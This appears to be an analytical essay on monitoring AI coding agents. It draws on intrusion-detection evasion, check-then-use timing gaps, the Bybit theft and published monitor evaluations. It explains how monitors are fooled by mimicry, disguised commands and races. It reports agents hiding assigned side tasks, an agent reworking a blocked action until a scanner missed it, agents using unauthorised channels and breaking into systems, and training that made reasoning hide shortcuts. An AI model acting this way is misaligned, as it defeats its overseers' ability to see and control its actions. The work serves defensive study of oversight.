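A monitor can instead look up details as needed. LangWatch's *How Judging Works*, the documentation for an agent-testing tool, describes a judge that normally sees every recorded step in full. If the record exceeds about 8,000 tokens, the judge gets an outline with each step's name, duration and identifier. It can then open individual steps or search the whole record, by default up to ten times before it must give a verdict.

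This keeps the initial text short without discarding anything, but the judge needs a reason to look up the details. The outline leaves out arguments, so deleting a branch might appear only as a command that ran for 300 milliseconds. LangWatch partly addresses the problem of missing records. If a requirement concerns what the agent did internally and no record of its steps has arrived, the judge must call the result inconclusive and may not rely on the agent's account in the conversation.

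People can check for omissions by reading a random sample of the original sessions, including ones whose summaries look harmless. If they read 300 sessions with harmless-looking summaries and found no harm, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such summaries conceal harm. Among a million such sessions, though, almost 10,000 could still be harmful. Random checks can therefore show that a summarizer is broadly reliable, but they are unlikely to find a rare session that someone has disguised.

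## Making the approved text match what runs

A rendering can include every relevant detail and still differ from what happens. The computer may interpret a command differently than the monitor does, a file or branch may change after the check, or the software that displays the action may show something false. All of these problems arose before AI agents existed, in network monitoring, operating systems and digital payments.

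### When the monitor and the computer read differently

Data crosses the internet in packets, small pieces that the receiving computer puts back together. A network intrusion detection system copies the packets as they pass and searches them for signs of an attack. Unlike Forrest's detector, it usually runs on a different machine from the one it protects, so it has to predict what that machine will do with each packet.

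Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed how these predictions go wrong. The monitor's copy of a message gains text the computer never processed when the monitor accepts a packet that the computer rejects, and loses part of the real message when the monitor rejects a packet that the computer accepts. Either error can break up the pattern the monitor is looking for. Making the monitor stricter isn't enough to solve the problem, because a stricter monitor picks up less false text but misses more of the real message.

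Some of these errors are ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to check whether a packet is damaged. Others would remain even if the monitor examined the packets more carefully. When two pieces of a message overlap and their contents conflict, the receiving computer has to keep one version and discard the other. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux and several other systems sometimes kept the newer data. A monitor can't determine which message the receiving computer will assemble unless it has information about that computer's operating system. Even that information may not be enough, because a computer that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept.

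Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial network intrusion detection systems and found all four vulnerable to every type of attack they tried. They call a problem ambiguous when the monitor needs a second source of information to reach an important conclusion about a packet. The monitor has a complete copy of the traffic, but the information it lacks is on another machine, so even the best possible monitor that sees only the traffic would still make some errors (the Bayes error).

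Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, identified three sources of ambiguity that an attacker can exploit:

- The monitor's analysis of the protocol, the rules for exchanging data, is incomplete.
- The monitor doesn't know how the receiving computer treats cases that different systems handle differently.
- The monitor doesn't know the route to the receiving computer, so it can't tell whether a packet will arrive.

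Careful programming can complete the protocol analysis, but it can't supply facts about the computer or the route. An attacker may be able to learn them by probing the computer. Handley and colleagues explain that raising an alarm at every odd packet would not help much, because harmless traffic contains many of them. Such an alarm also shows only that an attack might be in progress, not what it is.

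### Rewriting traffic into one form

Handley and colleagues proposed a normalizer, a device that intercepts incoming traffic and rewrites it before it reaches the monitor. For example, if two versions of the same data conflict, the normalizer can replace the later version with the earlier one. The monitor and the receiving computer then get the same data, whichever version the computer would have kept. The researchers worked systematically through the protocols and found more than 70 possible changes of this kind.

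Their program, norm, processed 100,000 packets per second when copying traffic within a computer's memory. They estimated from this that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a link carrying 100 megabits per second in both directions.

Handley and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of rewriting. The normalizer needs memory to keep track of unfinished messages. Some changes slow down connections, and others interfere with legitimate uses. For example, each packet has a limit on how many times machines along the route can forward it. Raising a low limit ensures that the packet won't expire before it arrives, but it breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring along the way. Handley and colleagues leave such choices to each site.

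An attacker can also try to fill the normalizer's memory. When a monitor that only watches traffic fails, the traffic continues unobserved. A normalizer can instead stop the traffic when it fails, but an attacker might exploit this to cut off legitimate users.

A shell command is ambiguous in much the same way. A command to delete the folder "build" can delete different folders depending on where it runs. Anthropic's auto mode already removes one such ambiguity by requiring some folder deletions to name the exact path.

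A summary of an agent's action can't replace a normalizer, however clear it is, because the computer still runs the original command. In Handley's design, the computer receives the same rewritten traffic as the monitor. To get the same benefit, a developer's software would have to put the command into a standard form, with full paths and no variables, show that form to the monitor, and then run exactly that form. Rewriting commands this way might occasionally break a legitimate one, as normalization breaks traceroute.

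The standard form is also hard to produce correctly. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes this problem in Janus, a tool that restricts a program by checking its system calls. Janus needed the full name of each file to decide whether the program could open it. Its developers first wrote their own code to work out these names, but it was sometimes wrong because the same name can refer to different files for different programs. They eventually had the kernel, the core of the operating system, work out the name on behalf of the program that made the call.

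Janus also kept its own record of each program's network connections, but its developers overlooked one of the ways a program could change a connection. The record could then be wrong, and Janus could approve a connection that its rules prohibited. The developers were experienced, and other people reviewed the code, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel concluded that a monitor should avoid keeping a second copy of the system's state. For a monitor of an AI agent, this means checking the branch in Git when its contents matter, rather than inferring them from the agent's earlier commands.

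### When something changes after the check

Suppose the monitor confirms that the login branch has no unmerged work, but a colleague adds an afternoon's work to the branch before the monitor approves its deletion. The command then deletes the new work along with the branch. The description was accurate when the monitor read it but out of date by the time the command ran.

Security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Janus pauses a program at each system call, checks the call, and then lets the kernel carry it out. During the pause, another program may be able to change a file name that the kernel has yet to read, or make the same name refer to a different file. Either way, the kernel performs an action that Janus never approved.

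Banning particular changes did not ensure that the approved text matched what ran. Garfinkel describes three successive rules for links (file names that point to other files), each of which still left a way to reach a prohibited file. The file system offers so many ways to rename and redirect things that the developers could not list them all.

Watson, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), tested how often such gaps occurred in practice. A system call wrapper is software that checks or records calls on their way to the kernel. Watson successfully attacked three wrapper systems. One came with 23 wrappers for Unix systems, 16 of which had at least one timing flaw. Watson confirmed some of the flaws by experiment and found the rest by inspecting the code.

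The gaps often lasted only about 2 to 5 millionths of a second in the faster of two systems that Watson timed, and more than 30 millionths in the slower one. The attacks succeeded every time on both, and the longer gap made no measurable difference to the effort they took. A faster check therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can control the timing.

The language-model judges in the *StateMirror* comparison had median delays of at least 14.5 seconds, about three million times the longer gaps in Watson's faster system. An agent normally waits for the verdict, but its colleagues, other agents and any programs it has already started can continue working. A busy project may therefore change within 15 seconds even if nobody is trying to deceive the monitor.

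Watson's results also complicate the advice to give monitors more detail. Some of the wrappers without timing flaws looked only at which system call a program made. The kernel had already copied the call's number, so the wrapper and the kernel were certain to use the same one. But research on system-call mimicry showed that a detector is easy to fool with mimicry if it ignores arguments. Checking arguments such as file names and addresses makes mimicry harder, but it requires some assurance that the kernel will act on the same values.

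### Checking and using the same copy

In principle, the remedy is for the check and the operation to use the same protected copy of the request. Janus copies file names and network addresses into memory that ordinary programs can't change, where both the checker and the kernel read them. This protection took about a quarter of the code in Janus's kernel module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines. Watson describes a broader version called message passing, in which the kernel receives the whole request as one bundle and doesn't go back to the program for more.

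A protected copy preserves the wording of a request, but the file named in the request can still change. To prevent that, the operating system has to perform the check as part of the operation, while it holds a lock that stops anyone else from changing the file. Watson recommends security frameworks built into the kernel, which make this possible. They don't remove every timing flaw, but they let developers avoid those that come with wrappers. *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson's summary of the work on Light Blue Touchpaper, advises against wrappers unless one is willing to redesign the operating system around message passing.

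A language model is poorly suited to checks inside the kernel, because few developers would want to lock a shared branch for 15 seconds every time an agent proposed to change it. They could instead make the approval conditional on the branch staying the same. The deletion command would name the exact version the monitor examined and fail if the branch had since changed. Git's ordinary delete command already offers some of this protection, but a forced deletion skips that protection, so the monitor has to do its own check first.

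### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in digital currency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. The approvers reviewed transactions in a web interface made by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers had broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the interface's code, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the altered code affected only specific Bybit wallets, which would have made it harder for other customers to notice the change.

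The signers saw what appeared to be a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. At least three people gave genuine signatures, but their approvals offered little independent protection because they had all relied on the same false display. Three monitors reading the same misleading rendering would have the same weakness.

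The signers had another source of information, because they kept their keys on separate hardware devices that can display a transaction before the user approves it. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped investigate the theft, told Communications of the ACM that they signed without verifying the full details on the device. Such devices often show raw code that few people can read, so the signers may have had no display that was both accurate and readable.

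Bybit also used an AI system to look for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point explained that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction may appear normal if the attackers gained access by deception. The system also probably did not monitor the altered interface.

### What you see is what you sign

The stolen currency is used on Ethereum, a network that records payments and runs programs called smart contracts. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced a standard and a public registry intended to make Ethereum transactions readable. The goal is "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the text on the screen should describe the transaction that the signature authorizes. Bruikman cites the Bybit theft as one of the losses that unreadable transactions contributed to.

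Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) proposed the format in *ERC-7730* a year before the theft, and it is still officially a draft. The developer of a smart contract writes a descriptor, a small file that lists the contract's exact addresses and specifies how to display each function. When a user is about to sign, the wallet software checks the contract's address against those in the descriptor, reads the values from the transaction, and inserts them into a fixed sentence. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a tutorial for developers, gives the example "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH", where USDC and WETH are digital currencies.

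The amounts in this sentence come from the transaction, so the descriptor's author can't simply make them up. But the word "swap" comes from the descriptor, and it is misleading if the function does something else. Users therefore still have to trust whoever wrote or checked the descriptor.

Anyone can submit a descriptor to the registry. Maintainers screen it for errors and signs of malice, and independent auditors can publish signed statements that it is accurate. According to the tutorial, a listing in the registry is not an endorsement. Each wallet developer decides which registries and auditors to trust, and a descriptor that several auditors have confirmed should be trusted more.

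Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could abuse the formatting to make a dangerous transaction look harmless. A worthless currency might have the same name as a well-known one. An attacker could also choose a name that changes the meaning of the whole sentence, or a value so long that it pushes important information off a small screen. The standard therefore requires wallets to warn users when they can't verify a name, and recommends showing the full address next to any more readable label.

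Agent developers could build renderings in the same way. For a deletion, their software could fill in a sentence such as "delete branch X from server Y" with the branch and server from the tool call, and a monitor would read it alongside the command. The warnings about names would also apply, because somebody chose the name of each branch. If the name contains a reassuring phrase, the rendering should make clear that the phrase is part of the name, not the software's description.

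Clear Signing helps most when the device that shows the sentence is separate from the software that may have been altered. Similarly, the program that renders actions for a monitor should run where the agent can't edit it. If the agent can change the program or its templates, the text given to the monitor may be clear and complete but false.

### Checking the result before it becomes final

An accurate description of a request may still not describe its result. In October 2026, the Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports the network's development, pointed out that a valid signature doesn't guarantee the outcome a user wanted. Alongside Clear Signing, it is exploring ways for users to set conditions on the outcome.

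*EIP-7906*, a draft proposal by Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues (2025), would let a user or wallet attach a small checking program to a transaction. After the transaction's other steps run, the program can read the resulting changes, including changes to balances and to the stored data and code of contracts. If the result breaks one of the user's conditions, the network discards those changes. The user still pays the transaction fee, because otherwise an attacker could make the network do large amounts of work for free.

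This check avoids much of the timing problem because it runs after everything else in the transaction and examines the actual changes. It also depends less on the wording of the request, since a limit on how much can leave the wallet applies however the transaction is described. However, the condition has to come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. If an altered interface wrote both the transaction and the check, it could leave out the condition that mattered.

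Even this record compares only the state before and after the transaction, so it doesn't show a value that changed and then changed back. It also omits stored data removed by some bulk deletions, because listing all of it could take unlimited work. The program can still read the events that contracts logged during the transaction, which may reveal some of the intermediate steps.

A coding agent could likewise run a command on a copy of the project, and the monitor could review the list of changed files before the developer's software accepted the changes. This would work for edits and deletions whose effects stay inside the copy, but not for emails or uploads, because discarding the copy does not recall data already sent. Watson raised a similar objection to a proposal to detect and repair violations after a system call, because some calls have complex side effects, such as opening a connection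 to another machine.

### Judging what a command will run

Existing monitors of coding agents use some of these ideas. Anthropic tells auto mode's monitor to judge an action by its impact instead of the command's wording. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the monitor judges the program. It judges a chain of commands as one action. If a script assembles a command from parts, Anthropic wants the monitor to work out the full command before letting the script run.

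The monitor can do this because its rendering includes the agent's earlier tool calls. Most edits inside a project run without a check, but the text of a new file stays in the transcript, so the monitor can examine it for harmful code when the agent asks to run the file. This works only if the command to run the file reaches the monitor.

The monitor has less information to judge by when the agent runs a program it didn't write during the session. The contents of a script that was already in the project would normally appear in the transcript only as a tool result, which auto mode's filter removes. Anthropic's default rules partly cover this gap by treating code copied from outside repositories as untrusted. For an existing script inside the project, the monitor may have little more than a file name and the user's request.

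Even with the full text of a script, the monitor has to predict what another program will do with it. The network monitors in Ptacek and Newsham's tests failed at the same kind of task. A language model can often follow a short script, but the result may depend on a setting, a file or a server reply that isn't in the rendering. The script might also change between the check and the run, perhaps because another program reformats or updates it. A developer could guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the script the monitor read and refusing to run any other version.

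### Limiting approval to one exact action

In OpenAI's Codex, a user who disagrees with the reviewing agent can open a list of up to ten recent denials and choose one action to allow. OpenAI says this approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context, and doesn't extend to similar actions later. The reviewing agent also reviews the retry. It is given the user's decision but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

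Denials apply more broadly than approvals. After a denial, Codex instructs the main agent not to seek the same outcome through a workaround or other indirect means. This difference makes sense because an agent could use an approval for a whole category of actions to do something the user never considered, and could get around a denial that covered only the exact wording by making a trivial change to the command. But the rule against workarounds depends on the agent following an instruction, whereas the software itself can record that a permission is for one retry.

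Standing rules approve every command that begins in a certain way. OpenAI advises users to keep them specific, because broad rules often remove the boundary the reviewing agent is supposed to guard.

Even an exact approval may not fix everything that determines a command's effect. How much protection it gives depends on what it fixes.

| What the approval fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|
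| The exact command | The script it runs, and the files or branches it names |
| The command and the script's contents | The files or branches that the script changes |
| The command, the script and the version of each file or branch | Replies from other machines, and anything nobody thought to fix |
| The result, checked before it becomes final | Effects that have already left the system |

Claude Code checks the current state with Git's status report before a destructive command, which supplies some of the missing facts. This helps most if the check happens as late as possible and the command runs only if nothing has changed since. Anthropic describes the check but doesn't mention such a condition, so a change during the monitor's review could still matter. In Codex, sending a retry back for review gives the reviewing agent another chance to run checks of its own, which it rarely does.

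### Records from the operating system

A developer can also have the operating system record the files a command opens and the network connections it makes. This record doesn't depend on the agent's explanation or on the monitor's prediction of what a script will do, and the developer can compare it with the approved rendering. If the monitor approved a local cleanup and the record includes a connection to an unfamiliar server, someone should find out why.

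But such records can be wrong if the recorder and the kernel read a request at different times. In one of Watson's tests, an experimental feature of Sudo, a program for running commands with another user's privileges, logged command lines that differed from those the kernel ran. Watson found similar flaws in several wrappers designed to detect intruders. A recorder inside the kernel can avoid this by logging the same copy of the request that the kernel uses.

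*Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) revisits the pitfalls of intercepting system calls, one way to collect these records, and presents a system called K23 as a solution. Evaluating a monitor that relies on operating-system records therefore requires evidence that the recorder is reliable, as well as evidence about the monitor's judgement.

An accurate record can also miss effects that an agent causes through another program. Garfinkel points out that a restricted program may reach a file by asking a background service to open it. If the recorder follows only the restricted program, the log shows the message to the service but not the file being opened. An agent that works through a browser or a background service could create the same gap. Recording those programs too would help, but someone would then have to match each of their actions to the agent's request.

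The record also leaves out what happens on other machines. When an agent deletes a branch from a shared server, the agent's computer records a program sending data to that server. If the connection is encrypted, a record of network events may not show which branch the agent named. The server's own log would show the deletion, so a monitor might need records from both machines.

Garfinkel adds that software that only observes system calls is in some ways at a disadvantage compared with a sandbox. It has to track whatever the program does, whereas a sandbox can refuse a call that would make later calls hard to interpret.

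The record does not show what the user wanted either, so a monitor would also need the user's messages to recognise that a cleanup had deleted a file the user asked to keep.

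## Tests of monitors and evidence from agents in use

How much protection a monitor needs against disguised harm depends on agents' ability to disguise it and their tendency to do so. An agent has the ability if it can make a harmful action look harmless when told to. Its tendency is how often it does this without being told, and detection is how often a particular monitor notices. An agent may be able to deceive its monitor even if it never tries to in tests. A monitor may also miss a careful attempt despite catching every clumsy one.

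### Hidden tasks in METR's tests

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, measured how well agents could complete side tasks and how well monitors could detect them. It gave each agent an ordinary main task, such as looking up an election result, and a side task to complete without alerting the monitor. The side tasks ranged from copying a line of text into a file to installing software with a known security flaw. The monitor read the main task and the transcript, but not the instruction about the side task, and estimated how likely the agent was to have pursued something else. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs with no side task.

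With GPT-5 as the agent, monitors caught an average of 52% of the completed side tasks when they couldn't read its reasoning and 80% when they could. METR corrected these figures in July 2026, and its original figures showed a much larger difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which may have left out the revealing parts. There may also have been less to gain, because the monitors already caught most of Claude's side tasks without the reasoning. The two agents' results came from different sets of runs, so they don't show which agent was better at hiding.

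Detection rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. METR measures a model's capability by how long a person would need to do the software tasks the model can complete. When the monitor couldn't read the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's figure to the monitor's helped predict whether the side task would go unnoticed. A developer who upgrades the agent but keeps the old monitor can therefore expect it to miss more side tasks.

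Agents rarely disguised their side tasks successfully. Most behaved suspiciously, and some older ones stated in plain text that they had a hidden task. Monitors often described the odd behaviour accurately but judged it not suspicious enough to flag, an error that a fuller rendering of the agent's actions would not fix. The strongest monitors mostly failed when the agent could work out the answer in its hidden reasoning and only had to write a few words to a file. The transcript may then contain almost nothing that distinguishes the side task from ordinary note-taking, and METR doubts that anyone should expect a monitor to catch it.

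METR calls these results early. It used six main tasks and nine side tasks, and each threshold depended on about six of the 120 harmless runs. Nobody had trained the agents to conceal anything or searched hard for instructions that would help, so the tests probably understate how well the same models could conceal their actions with training or better instructions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and agents and monitors have improved since.

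Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* that agents are substantially harder to detect when they know they are being monitored.

### What agents do when nobody asks for harm

METR's agents hid a side task because they had instructions to. To measure how often agents choose sabotage on their own, researchers put an agent in a situation where sabotage would be useful and let it choose. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes 17 simulated workplaces of this kind, in which Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. Many of these cases came from overeagerness, including pursuing a goal too hard or getting carried away with playing a role. The scenarios encourage sabotage, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. The 2% to 3% also includes misbehaviour that the agent didn't try to make look harmless.

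Google tested a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, more directly on its behaviour towards monitors. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is good evidence of how the model tends to behave in those tests, but it doesn't show that the model would fail if it tried to sabotage monitoring. The warning from Trębacz and colleagues about harmless-looking requests from a scheming model therefore still applies.

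A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and could sabotage safety research. The institute measures whether the model sabotages the research and, separately, whether it can tell an evaluation from real use. If it can, good behaviour in the simulation is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

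Text can also become less informative without any plan to deceive. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, unconnected with any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same.

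A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have detected fewer shortcuts even as the model took more of them. Ordinary training pressure can therefore produce part of the effect of a mimicry attack. Developers who penalise what a model writes in its reasoning may teach it to leave out the evidence that their monitors use.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Tests can only approximate real work, so records from agents in use are valuable. OpenAI published some in March 2026, in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, by Williams, Sun and colleagues. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the whole session, including everything the agent read, its tool calls and its hidden reasoning, which is much more than Auto-review receives. It covers 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder comes from unusual or local set-ups. It reviews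 sessions after the agent has acted, and more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions for review. Some agents had disguised commands to get past restrictions. OpenAI attributed such behaviour to agents being too eager to finish the user's task, and reported no sign that they had goals of their own.

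Agents in ordinary use therefore sometimes make an action look like something else without being told to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case in more detail. An automatic scanner blocked an action by an agent designed to work for very long periods, and the agent changed the form of the action until the scanner no longer recognised it. This was a mimicry attack in Wagner and Soto's sense, against a check much simpler than a language model. But the agent explained what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read either would have had little trouble detecting it.

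OpenAI paused the agent's use inside the company. It then added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it, because each step can look acceptable on its own. The company replayed a small set of situations in which the agent had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replay measures protection against problems people had already identified. The agent also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the comparison is approximate.

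### Why few alerts don't prove few attacks

The zero at OpenAI's highest severity level is reassuring only if the monitor would have noticed such a case. Let H be the expected number of highest-severity sessions in the period, and f the monitor's false-negative rate on them. The expected number of alerts is H(1 − f). If no alert occurs, and the sessions are independent, one can be 95% confident that this number is below about 3. It follows that

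H < 3 / (1 − f).

If the monitor misses 10% of these sessions, a count of zero makes it unlikely that there were more than three or four. If it misses 99%, there could have been as many as 300. If agents conceal such harm perfectly, the monitor misses every session (f = 1) and the count sets no upper limit.

The alerts can't reveal f, because a successfully concealed action never appears among them. The disguised commands that OpenAI found had failed to evade this monitor, whether or not their disguises worked against the restriction. A lack of highest-severity alerts is still some evidence against frequent, clumsy sabotage, but it is much weaker evidence against rare, careful sabotage.

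OpenAI's monitor closes two of the gaps in Auto-review because it reads sandboxed actions and the agent's reasoning. It would still have trouble detecting a harmful action if the reasoning left out the plan, or if the fact that made the action harmful never appeared in the session.

A few months later, OpenAI had a serious incident that people were slow to recognise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training and in cybersecurity tests communicated through channels they had no permission to use. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know its significance. A security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first known message on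 12 May, started the investigation that uncovered the rest.

The agents in this incident ran with reduced safeguards, and many wrote openly about what they were doing, so it is not evidence of mimicry. It does show that agents can do a great deal of unwanted things during a long period without a serious alert, and that a warning noticed by one team may not reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI later used the investigation's findings to improve its monitors, searched the records with them, and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during one of the training runs. Better monitors can therefore find past harm, provided the company has kept the full transcripts.

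### When the agent's reasoning misleads

The closest real case to a harmful action that looked harmless may not have involved any attempt to deceive. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents that occurred during tests by an outside partner. Claude was told in these tests that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet.

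In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later ran its monitoring on the transcript, as *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions with the agent's reasoning included, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the user's messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic concluded that the talk of a simulation "convinces the monitor the activity is permitted".

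The figures count actions, many of which may have been harmless on their own, so 50% doesn't mean the monitor overlooked half the harm. The difference is still very large, and only the reasoning had changed. The monitor did much better with less text, as Anthropic found when it chose the inputs for auto mode.

In METR's tests, by contrast, including the agent's reasoning improved detection by 28 percentage points. The reasoning tended to reveal a plan that the agent had been told to hide, whereas in the Anthropic incident it contained a false belief, which the monitor accepted. Whether to include reasoning therefore depends on which of these failures a developer expects. A developer could also run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when they disagree. This would give some protection against both failures, but would require a second review.

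Anthropic also searched old transcripts for similar events. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Network addresses are useful to search for because they stay the same even if the agent believes it is in a simulation. But Anthropic designed the search after learning about the four incidents, so finding them again is only a modest test of the search. The search also provides less evidence about harm that involves no internet access.

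### Visible danger in Anthropic's tester study

The commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers were plainly dangerous, so the catch rates of 13.6% for people and 89% for the monitor, auto mode, measure vigilance rather than resistance to mimicry. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

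If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused 6, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were apparently harder for both people and the monitor to judge, perhaps because their danger was less obvious. A second reviewer is of limited use if it finds the same actions hard to judge, and a capable attacker would look for such actions.

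Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm of this kind appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the tester study, and the data come from real projects. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The sample also leaves out sessions that looked harmless, a limitation it shares with Anthropic's 52 overeager actions.

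### What synthetic attacks can show

Serious harm is rare in ordinary sessions, and Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations to test a monitor properly. Developers therefore use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain a harmful action, and measure how many the monitor flags. Apollo's pilot with auto mode used such attacks.

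A single synthetic attack that gets past the monitor shows that at least one harmful action has a rendering the monitor accepts, which is all that Wagner and Soto's condition requires. Synthetic attacks also allow controlled comparisons. A tester can keep the harmful action fixed, add or remove one fact in the rendering, and repeat the test enough times to average out random variation. The tester can then attribute any change in the verdict to that fact.

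A low miss rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because evaluators can get one in good faith by testing only easy attacks. Griffin and colleagues found that the measured miss rate of one former OpenAI monitor ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on which test attacks they used, even though the agent's work and the intended harms stayed the same.

Because the attacks are staged, tests can overstate or understate how often a monitor would catch real ones. Testers often tell a model to do something harmful and then remove that instruction before the monitor reads the transcript. The model may still mention the removed instruction, which makes the attack easier to spot. But Griffin and colleagues saw monitors excuse such an agent because it seemed to have imagined the instruction and made an honest mistake.

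Real failures can also take forms that testers didn't think of. A mistaken belief that events were simulated misled Anthropic's monitor, and Griffin and colleagues know of no published test that had produced such a belief. They argue that anyone who uses synthetic attacks to show that a monitor works should explain why those attacks resemble the harm expected in use. A common answer is to make the attacks harder than real ones, since a monitor that catches them should catch easier ones too. But if the monitor then does badly, its developer can dismiss the attacks as unrealistic, and there is no agreed way to decide when that is fair.

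### From a flag to a person's decision

A flag prevents nothing unless someone or something acts on it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic and OpenAI on this point. It examines how the two companies report on the monitors that review their internal agents' work after the agents have acted.

Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts before a human reviews them, and Anthropic does not publish how many remain. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported. GovAI responds that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, which does not include mimicry attacks.

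The loss between a flag and a decision can be large. Let m be the share of attacks that the monitor flags, s the share of those that survive later filters, and h the share of the remainder that human reviewers recognise as serious. The share of attacks that lead to a response is then

m × s × h.

If m is 90%, s is 50% and h is 90%, only about 40% of attacks lead to a response, although the published detection rate would be 90%.

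According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. AI agents often review the flagged transcripts first. If those agents reliably rank the most serious cases highest, reading 50 may be enough. But a summary that makes a serious case look routine can keep people from seeing it, even though the monitor flagged it. The figures alone don't show which outcome is more common.

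GovAI asks companies to close this gap by publishing what happens to synthetic attacks at each stage:

- the share of agents' output that monitors cover, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It adds that these numbers are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such monitoring. Griffin and colleagues list more recent reports with tests on synthetic attacks, including Google DeepMind's on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and OpenAI's on GPT-6.2 Astra in November. More companies now report a miss rate, but they measure it on different attacks, so ranking the monitors by these rates would be a mistake.

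Outsiders can check some of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses reviews by independent experts working inside a company and, based on a METR pilot, recommends internal monitoring as a practical subject. Such experts could read the flags that a company's filters had discarded. Published detection rates don't include this information. The work can be expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages between agents. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and running the AI models that helped with the analysis cost about $400,000. Findings can also go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitors and the agents they deploy.
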